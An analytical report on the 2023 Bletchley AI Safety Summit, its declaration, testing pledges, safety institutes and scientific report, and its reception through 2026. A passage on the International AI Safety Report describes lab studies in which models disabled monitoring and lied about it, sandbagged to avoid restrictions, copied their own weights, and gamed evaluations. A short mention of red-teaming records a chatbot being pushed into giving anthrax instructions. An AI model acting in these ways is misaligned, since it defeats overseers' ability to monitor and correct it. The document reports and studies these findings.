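# How the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit Has Been Judged Since

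## What was agreed at Bletchley Park and how it was first judged

The first international summit on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, the AI Safety Summit, took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT was released. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted it at Bletchley Park, the estate near London where Alan Turing and other codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), including ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and representatives of some civil society groups.

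The meeting produced a joint declaration by 28 countries and the European Union, a statement on testing AI models from a smaller group, and a plan for a scientific report. Britain and the United States also announced new state bodies for studying AI that week. These were separate agreements with different backers and levels of commitment, but people often speak of them as one, as even well-placed observers did within days.

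### The Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration is mostly about "frontier AI", which usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2023, these were systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the term a little more broadly, also including narrow systems, built for particular tasks, if their capabilities could cause harm.

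The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in these models. Deliberate harm is misuse by people, while unintentional harm includes what they called issues of control, where a system does not act as the humans in charge of it intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they added disinformation as a risk that frontier systems might amplify. They were worried partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They did not define "catastrophic", and the words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the text, although much of the criticism was about existential risk.

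The Bletchley Declaration also addresses present-day harms. Its signatories listed bias, privacy, fairness, transparency and human rights among the issues that need attention, and called all of them critically important. But for this broad range of risks they promised only general cooperation through existing international bodies. Their specific agenda covers only frontier risk. Governments would identify the risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own policies in response, including better tools for safety testing and more expertise inside the state, though national approaches may differ. The signatories also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, to keep talking, and to meet again in 2024.

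That meeting is the only item in the Declaration with a date. The Declaration doesn't require any government to pass a law, spend money or stop a model. It provides no way to check whether signatories keep their word and no penalty if they don't. The signatories wrote that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in the short document. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, called the Declaration more a symbolic first step than a roadmap, but considered the signatures of both the US and China a notable achievement.

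The Bletchley Declaration is worded so loosely that a signatory can lose interest in it, or change its mind about the risks, without breaking any particular promise. That makes it hard to say later whether the agreement has held.

The Bletchley Declaration was impressive mainly for the range of countries that signed it. The 28 countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda and most of the large European states. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

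### The testing statement

On the second day a smaller group discussed pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported Sunak as saying that, until then, only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety, and that governments should not rely on those companies to "mark their own homework".

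The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the backers as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, India, Brazil and Indonesia are not on the list, nor is any country in Africa, the Middle East or the rest of Latin America. None of the companies is Chinese.

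Confusion about who had made the testing commitment began with *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023), which credited it to 28 governments and named China, Brazil, India and Indonesia among the signatories. This was wrong, as Reuters had reported on 2 November that the list did not include China. Cuéllar made the error even though he was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank whose staff had helped with the summit.

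It is less clear why China did not agree to the testing proposal. China may have refused, or Britain may never have seriously sought its agreement. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), China's technology ministry declined to give a reason. The ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, attended a meeting on the second day, although Britain had not listed Wu as a participant and Wu was not in the group photograph. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said the day before that some sessions were for "like-minded countries".

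Bletchley produced a broad agreement about risk, which depended on rival countries, and a narrower one about testing, which depended on allies and a few companies. A dispute between the United States and China might make the agreement on risk meaningless without affecting the one on testing. The testing agreement might fail on its own if the US government or a few of the companies changed their minds.

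The narrow agreement went further than the Declaration, though not as far as its publicity suggested. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that frontier models get outside evaluations before and after release. The tests were to look for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments also planned to invest in their own capacity for testing, share results with other countries where they safely could, and work towards common standards "in due course". In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving responsibility for safety solely with the companies. The chair's summary is stronger still. It states that the participants "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and that the companies agreed to support independent evaluation.

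The testing statement commits no named company to handing over a particular model by a particular date, and it sets no rule for what should follow if a test goes badly. Reporters noticed the gap at once. Sunak had already announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their systems, and he did not explain what the November deal added. TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) pointed out that he also did not say whether testers would receive a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, or could only send it questions and read the answers.

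Participants discussed tougher ideas but put them off to later summits. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some proposed that governments treat certain models as dangerous until proved safe, with "gates" to pass before release. Others wanted governments to test models much earlier, during training. The criticism that Bletchley failed to deliver binding rules is correct, but the participants had not agreed to any.

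### The scientific report and the institutes

The plan for a scientific report drew the widest support. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) lists 29 countries and the European Union. The list includes China, as well as Mexico, which is missing from the Declaration's list. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the work, advised by a panel of representatives of the participating countries. The report was to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, without new experiments or policy recommendations, and to appear before the next summit. It has since become the International AI Safety Report. Its limited scope probably made it easier to support, since a government could back it without accepting any policy that might follow.

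The new state bodies were national projects and needed no treaty. An AI safety institute is a state body that studies and tests advanced AI models; it cannot license or ban them unless a law gives it that power. Sunak turned an existing government taskforce into the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). Its mission, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its early tests would cover four areas:

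- help that a model might give to people planning cyberattacks or seeking weapons
- harms to society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

The government said the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would have no responsibility for release decisions.

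US Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute on 1 November, during the summit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, listed the British and American institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes. That is fair for the British one. The American one was part of a package of US measures that some commentators thought had upstaged the hosts, and it is debatable how much credit Bletchley deserves for it.

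### The first verdicts

Sympathetic commentators mostly praised the summit for taking place at all. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, conceded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that both the Declaration and the testing agreement were thin on detail, but argued that the realistic alternative was no summit. He said that nobody had held such a conversation when engineers were building the internet, and that the world had suffered cyberattacks ever since as a result. In his view, Bletchley had at least produced the outline of a framework and a community of policymakers who would meet again in South Korea and France.

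Martin also saw disagreement behind the politeness. Some participants feared human extinction, others thought the dangers were small compared with the benefits, and a middle group, including Martin, saw a set of separate and manageable problems, from disinformation to bioweapons. All of them could agree to monitor extreme risks, but not on how much effort to devote to them. Martin drew a warning from cybersecurity, where governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and neglected the ordinary software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption.

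Matthew Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, reached a similar conclusion on different grounds. Gill compared the results with what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier and put them at the upper end of plausible outcomes. He judged that Sunak had met his aims, though they were narrow. Gill doubted that Britain could keep the lead and noted that governments were still trying to catch up with the companies.

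The best-organised criticism came before the summit opened. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the British and American trade union federations, published an open letter calling it "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) sets out their objections to a "closed door event" that gave the companies a privileged place and dwelt on speculative dangers. Their own examples of harm were a worker fired by an algorithm, a loan applicant unfairly profiled by one, and people living under biometric surveillance. Because the letter predates the summit, it is evidence about the guest list and the agenda, not the results. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that signed the letter, told TIME as the summit closed that industry had captured the conversation,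 but she welcomed a late shift towards nearer-term risks and saw it reflected in the Declaration.

Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, praised the joint signature of China, the EU and the United States, but suggested that 27 countries may find it easier to unite around vague, distant risks than around divisive problems such as election disinformation or copyright. If they are right, so many countries signed partly because of the subject, and their agreement is weaker evidence of willingness to act than the headlines suggested. They also complained that guests from outside government learned of their invitations a month or less beforehand, which made it hard for people who needed visas and travel money to come.

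### Later summits and three tests

Further summits followed in Seoul (21–22 May 2024), Paris (10–11 February 2025) and New Delhi (from 16 February 2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the next for 21–22 June 2027 in Geneva. As the series grew, assessors could judge Bletchley by more than its own documents. They have used three tests, often without saying which one they were using.

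One way to judge the summit is by whether the safety institutes, the scientific report and the summit series survive. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, updated in 2026, takes this approach and objects that the summits still run on informal arrangements and an improvised secretariat.

Another way to judge the summit is by whether governments still agree on what people call the "Bletchley consensus". This is the position that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, that governments should build their own ability to assess it, and that rival powers should discuss it together. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) judges the summit this way. So does any argument that starts from the Paris summit, where China and about 60 other countries signed the final statement but the United States and Britain did not (RTHK, 2025).

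The last test is whether the companies behave differently, which pledges alone can't show. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges from Seoul, among the early achievements. The British AI Safety Institute provided more direct evidence of conduct when it reported, in its third progress report, that it had begun pre-deployment testing. But a company can let outsiders test a model and still release it as planned. Stronger evidence would be a model that its developer delayed, altered or withheld because of what the testers found.

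## The view that Bletchley endures in the institutions that followed it

Bletchley has done well if it is judged by whether its institutions survive. Three years later, Britain has a state body that tests leading AI models before release, and an international network of such bodies has ten members. A scientific report on advanced AI has reached its second edition, with advisers from 29 countries, including China. On this view, the Declaration was the lesser result, because an institute with a budget and trained staff keeps working after politicians lose interest, whereas governments can quietly forget a statement.

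The fullest version of the argument is the Oxford Martin School's 2025 memo on the future of the summits. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) made a version focused on Britain in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment in July, the week Andy Burnham became prime minister. They called the UK institute the "anchor" of Britain's leading role in international discussions of AI. They didn't mention Bletchley, but both achievements they listed, the institute's testing and the scientific report, go back to it.

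### Why the early summits worked

One of the three reasons Velasco and colleagues gave in the memo for the success of the Bletchley and Seoul summits was that they had a distinct niche. The OECD, the G7, the United Nations and the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched in 2018, all dealt with AI in general, and no other forum specialised in the most capable systems. Velasco and colleagues' model was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, which they thought succeeded partly because its scope was clearly defined.

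The summits also took place regularly without any formal structure, so each meeting could set a deadline for the next. In Seoul, for example, governments got AI companies to promise to present risk-management plans at the Paris summit nine months later.

The summits put pressure on governments and companies to act, partly because heads of government took part. Velasco and colleagues wrote that this pressure had strengthened AI companies' safety teams, and that other efforts, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, had built on the summit pledges.

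The claim about safety teams would matter a lot if true, but the memo contains no example of a team that gained influence. The "regular rhythm" is also thin evidence, because most of the memo was written before the Paris summit and so generalises from two meetings six months apart. The memo does note a weakness in the arrangement, that the first hosts had expertise in AI safety and later hosts might not.

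Many of the favourable assessors had a stake in what they were assessing. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's four primary authors, was at Oxford when it came out and a director of the UK institute by November 2026, as the heading of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the scientific report, co-wrote the memo, as did Scott Singer, who later helped write the report and then praised it in the Carnegie article. People who organised the earlier summits contributed at a workshop. The assessors may still be right, and insiders know things that outsiders don't, but their agreement should count for less than if they had reached it separately.

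### The UK institute

The best evidence for this view is the institute's funding, staff and access to models, which are matters of fact rather than opinion. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), reports that the British government set up the taskforce that became the institute with £100 million. By May 2026 the institute had £360 million in government backing, while its American counterpart was due to get about $10 million for the year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British figure probably covers several years, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large either way. DSIT (2026), the government department that runs the institute, said in its annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the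 most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers.

Much of the institute's work involves attacking models to find their weak points. Reporters from The New York Times watched four of its experts bombard a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The same team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and it shares the results with the companies so they can fix them.

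The institute has also been testing models' capabilities since November 2023, so it can show trends that no government could have shown from its own tests before Bletchley. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' average success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that the model would find and exploit security flaws. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Cavanaugh and Singer took this as a sign of how much Anthropic trusted the institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier said that a government testing body had sounded likely to go badly wrong, but that the British one moved as quickly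 as a start-up. Anthropic is one of the companies whose models the institute tests, so Clark's praise for the institute's competence does not prove that its testing is rigorous.

The institute has also survived two changes of prime minister, a change of governing party and a change of name. Matthew Gill doubted in 2023 that Britain could keep its lead, but it has done so in government testing of AI.

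Other countries have copied the UK institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, some of which had British help, and reports that several national institutes use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running tests. The institute also influenced Australia, which opened its own centre in 2026, a year after Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, went there to meet government leaders.

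The institute still can't regulate anyone, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their best models. It keeps much of its own research private, so outsiders can judge only part of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who called the institute "highly effective", also stressed that it relies on companies' goodwill for access. It lost that access for 17 days in autumn 2026.

### The network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the US institute was the first chair. Nearly the same governments had backed the testing statement at Bletchley, though that group included Germany and Italy and did not include Kenya. China and India signed the Declaration but aren't members of the network. The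 network therefore grew out of the narrow agreement on testing among allies, and its survival is little evidence of whether rival powers still agree on anything.

The members had already run a joint test before they met, according to a fact sheet on the network's launch from NIST (2024), the American standards agency. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the testing of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and its tendency to "closed-domain" hallucination, which means adding things that aren't in a text it has been given. They found that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could change the results.

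None of those topics is a catastrophic risk. The exercise was really a test of the institutes' own methods, and its findings are a serious problem for the network. If two institutes can get different results from the same model because they set up the test differently, governments can't safely rely on tests done abroad, and each has to repeat the work itself.

Since then the network has worked mostly on this problem. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists some basics that the members agreed on at a meeting in San Diego in 2025. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state how uncertain the results are, and allow for different languages and cultures.

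The members couldn't yet agree on other questions, and three institutes went on to write papers about them:

- Singapore's looked at how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, instead of the model alone.
- Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help an attacker or spoil future tests.
- France's advised evaluators with little money to start with light tests, and to work out beforehand which results would change a decision.

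The network finished its first best-practice document in time for its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for third-party evaluators, with four parts that cover choosing objectives and suitable benchmarks, keeping evaluations comparable, drawing out a model's best performance, and running tests with proper logs and checks for errors. The members plan to work on AI agents next, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

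This work is useful, and all ten founding members still belonged to the network in 2026. But they took more than a year and a half to produce the first guidance, which covers how to measure a model but not which results should worry a government or when an evaluator should recommend that a company hold a model back.

### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report is the most international of the institutions. Ninety-six experts contributed to its first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and more than 100 contributed to the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

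A team of independent researchers writes the text under Bengio's direction. Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to a group of senior scientists, to companies and civil society organisations, and to a panel of advisers nominated by governments and international bodies. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. The UK institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. Bengio wrote in the first edition that it was important that the British government had agreed the scientists would be completely independent.

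The report was meant to build international consensus on the science. It has probably survived because the UK government barred it from recommending policy. Its contributors disagree about several major questions, and China, India and the European Union would have been unlikely to keep nominating advisers to a body that told them how to regulate.

The project's contribution is easiest to see in its treatment of loss of control, the risk that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. After writing finished on the first edition in December 2024, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note that the results were relevant to loss of control, among other risks, but that there was no information yet to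 confirm or rule out a major new danger.

The second edition, published a year later, included evidence about o3 itself. It quoted the model's reasoning during safety evaluations, in which o3 raised the possibility that the task was a test. It also described laboratory experiments on other models. Some models disabled simulated monitoring after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. In one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own weights.

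Bengio and colleagues compared these results with three conditions for a real loss of control. A system would need the capability to escape control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. They judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the capability, partly because they couldn't work alone for long enough. They found too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would develop into a real loss of control, and experts still disagreed about whether such a loss was plausible. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The second edition does have more observations than the first, but there is not much more agreement about what they mean.

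Parts of it also went out of date quickly. In February 2026 it estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, The New York Times was reporting the UK institute's finding that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. These are different measures, and completing a task once isn't the same as completing it reliably, but a yearly report will struggle to keep up with changes of this size.

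In the report, Bengio and colleagues concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. This finding, from the scientists whom Bletchley brought together, casts doubt on the main method used by the institutes for which the summit is known.

### Which governments backed the report

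For the first edition, 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated advisers. The American adviser was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The second edition lists 29 countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, and the United States is the only one from the first edition that is missing.

According to Bengio's remarks in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter article, American officials gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. Bengio called the decision "largely symbolic", and the writers didn't need American permission. It is also unclear what a signature would have meant, since both editions carry a disclaimer that they don't represent the views of the governments that supported them. Still, the American government was the one that left, and most of the companies whose models the report is about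 are American.

The second edition is also narrower in scope. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the United Nations now has its own scientific panel that can deal with broader concerns.

### What the summit caused

An institution founded after Bletchley was not necessarily a result of it. The UK institute has the clearest history before the summit. Sunak's government announced the taskforce in the spring of 2023, originally to build British AI capability and encourage people to use the technology, though the government mentioned safety from the start. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The New York Times traced the institute to that meeting, while Ritchie and colleagues record that the three executives argued there for a British-led international summit. In June, Sunak announced the summit, and the government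 refocused the taskforce on safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned about the race to build powerful AI, in charge of it.

The summit and the institute seem to share an origin, rather than one having produced the other. Without a summit, Britain would very probably still have had a state body testing advanced models, because it already had the money, the leader and promises of access from three companies. The UK government described the institute as the next step after the taskforce. The summit added a deadline, public support from more companies, and an audience of foreign ministers who might want an institute of their own.

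Bletchley probably had less influence on the creation of the American institute. Just before the summit, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most advanced AI systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The government would have needed technical staff to interpret those reports even without the summit. Ritchie and colleagues describe the summit as a focal point at which countries, above all the United States, set out their positions. That suggests it affected the timing of the American announcements more than their content.

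The network is different, because it needed somebody to bring the institutes together. At the Seoul summit, governments called for it to grow, and that summit took place only because the countries at Bletchley had agreed to meet again. The G7 was already running its own process on AI and might have organised something similar, but the network also includes Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which aren't in the G7. Without the summits, there would probably have been some cooperation on testing, but among fewer countries.

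The scientific report that Britain commissioned at the summit is the result that most clearly depended on Bletchley, though the UK institute is a more impressive achievement. The closest alternative to the report is the UN panel, which has 40 members and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its first annual report in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings, while Bengio's team had published an interim version of the British-commissioned report by May 2024. Even if the UN had acted in the same way without Bletchley, governments would have waited about two more years for an international assessment, and it would have focused less on the most advanced models.

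## The view that the agreement broke down, and the view that it was too narrow

Governments can keep their safety institutes running after they stop agreeing on why they founded them, so some assessors judge Bletchley by the agreement itself. They draw opposite lessons from the summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. One camp thinks governments abandoned the concern about catastrophic risk that they had shared at Bletchley. The other thinks the later summits were an improvement because the 2023 agreement included too few countries and too few kinds of harm.

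In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the agreement had broken down. He said he was one of many people in AI safety who had misjudged how fast political priorities were changing. After the New Delhi summit, Anda Bologa similarly wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that the world of Bletchley "has vanished".

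### Paris

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, the French special envoy on AI, defended the new title in an interview that Tech Policy Press quoted, saying that "safety" tends to focus on the risks. South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the name of the 2024 summit and added innovation and inclusion as core themes, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted.

The French government also wanted investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion plan for Europe. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

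Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had cut almost all discussion of risk from the event. People who wanted to present work on security threats or company safety plans had to do so in hotels around the city, and discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. The RUSI commentary *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". It also says the programme had no slot for the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Such deadlines were supposed to be a strength of the summit series, but this one depended on whether the next host cared about it.

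On the second day, US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) sets out his four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would make sure that AI created jobs. Vance also said the United States would not accept tighter foreign rules on its technology companies. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* opens with his line that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

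Vance also warned against buying cheap technology from "authoritarian regimes". *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) took this as a reference to China. The speech therefore went against the Bletchley consensus on talking to rivals as well as on catastrophic risk.

The official text of the final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Some reports give 61. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", as well as open, inclusive and sustainable. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But they promised no further work on catastrophic risk, and the only risks they agreed to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The statement doesn't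 mention frontier AI or loss of control.

### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign

The British and American refusals look like strong evidence of a breakdown, because Britain had founded the summit series and most leading AI companies are American. But the two governments seem to have had nearly opposite objections.

Britain complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. A British minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. If this was the real reason, Britain refused to sign because the statement kept too little of the Bletchley agreement.

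Some people doubted Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration a year later supports the doubters, because that text contains even less on global governance and doesn't mention national security either.

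The United States didn't give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned wide speculation that the Trump administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cited a report in The Times that American officials had wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text leaves out existential risk but covers the other two subjects. If the report was right, the Americans got what they wanted only on existential risk, which the French organisers had already been playing down.

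Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused to sign. Six of the original 28 countries are missing from the list of signatories: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Absence from the list doesn't prove that a country refused, and the other 22, including China, signed.

### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and its seven working groups covered subjects such as skills, science, energy use and access to computing power. Brazil and Japan chaired the one group on safety, called Safe and Trusted AI.

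The event was also far bigger than Bletchley. Attendance estimates range from 300,000 in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) to 600,000 in Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). The Brookings commentary called the event more of a trade show than a policy conference. The Indian government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges.

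"The conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park," Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, said in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. Singh insisted that the safety of frontier models was still on the agenda, but added that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". That is weak reassurance, since the Bletchley signatories were worried largely about models that didn't exist yet. A week earlier, according to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

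The declaration came out on 21 February, a day later than expected. Counts of its supporters differ because more countries joined afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations, and Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations fund for agriculture. Bologa's figure of "some 91 countries" counts the organisations as countries.

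Bologa was right, though, that the declaration doesn't use the words "risk" or "safety". The official text also omits "safe", "harm" and "frontier", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. In a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", the endorsers agreed that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects", and recognised voluntary measures led by industry.

The text was mild enough that Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. The United States endorsed it too, although Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The Brookings commentary suggested that the American endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. The endorsement may show only that the declaration required nothing of the United States.

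| | Bletchley (2023) | Paris (2025) | New Delhi (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| US, UK and China | All three | China only | All three |
| Catastrophic risk | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No mention; praise for earlier summits' work on safety | No mention; a short passage on security |
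| Promises | Identify shared risks, develop national policies, support safety research and meet again in 2024 | Address risks to information integrity, continue work on transparency and start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Continue cooperating, with voluntary platforms and guidelines for sharing tools and skills |

The companies' promises became weaker too. In Seoul, AI developers had agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. In New Delhi, 13 companies agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called this a retreat, but noted that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

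### How much the declarations prove

The three texts show that governments stopped stating a shared concern about catastrophic risk, but it is harder to tell whether they stopped having one. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that a summit's outcome depends largely on the host's priorities and resources. Britain wanted a text about frontier risk in 2023, and India wanted one about development in 2026. Of the 28 original Bletchley countries, all but Nigeria and Turkey also signed India's text, and it is unlikely that all 26 governments had changed their minds about the science. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself quoted Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

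There may also have been less agreement at Bletchley than the Declaration suggested. An article in Tech Policy Press, which welcomed the end of the "AI safety" label, argued that politicians in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them, and that the term "AI safety" was vague enough that they didn't have to do either. If so, the later summits exposed differences that already existed in 2023.

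That explanation doesn't work well for the United States. Its government supported the Bletchley Declaration and founded a safety institute in the same week, but a little over a year later its vice president mocked concern about safety. This change of position is the best evidence for the breakdown view, and the missing signatures in Paris add little to it.

### The case that Bletchley was too narrow

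The case for widening the summits begins with who was invited. Only three of the 28 countries at Bletchley were African. The rest of the continent, like most of the world, would use AI systems developed elsewhere and live with the consequences. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not adequately included the expertise and realities of the global south. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance group, agreed that this was a flaw in the field.

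For many of these governments, the more pressing danger is that AI will make other countries richer and leave theirs behind. In a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the global south to grow rich before their populations grow old. A summit devoted to the risks of models that only a few countries can build has little to offer governments with that worry.

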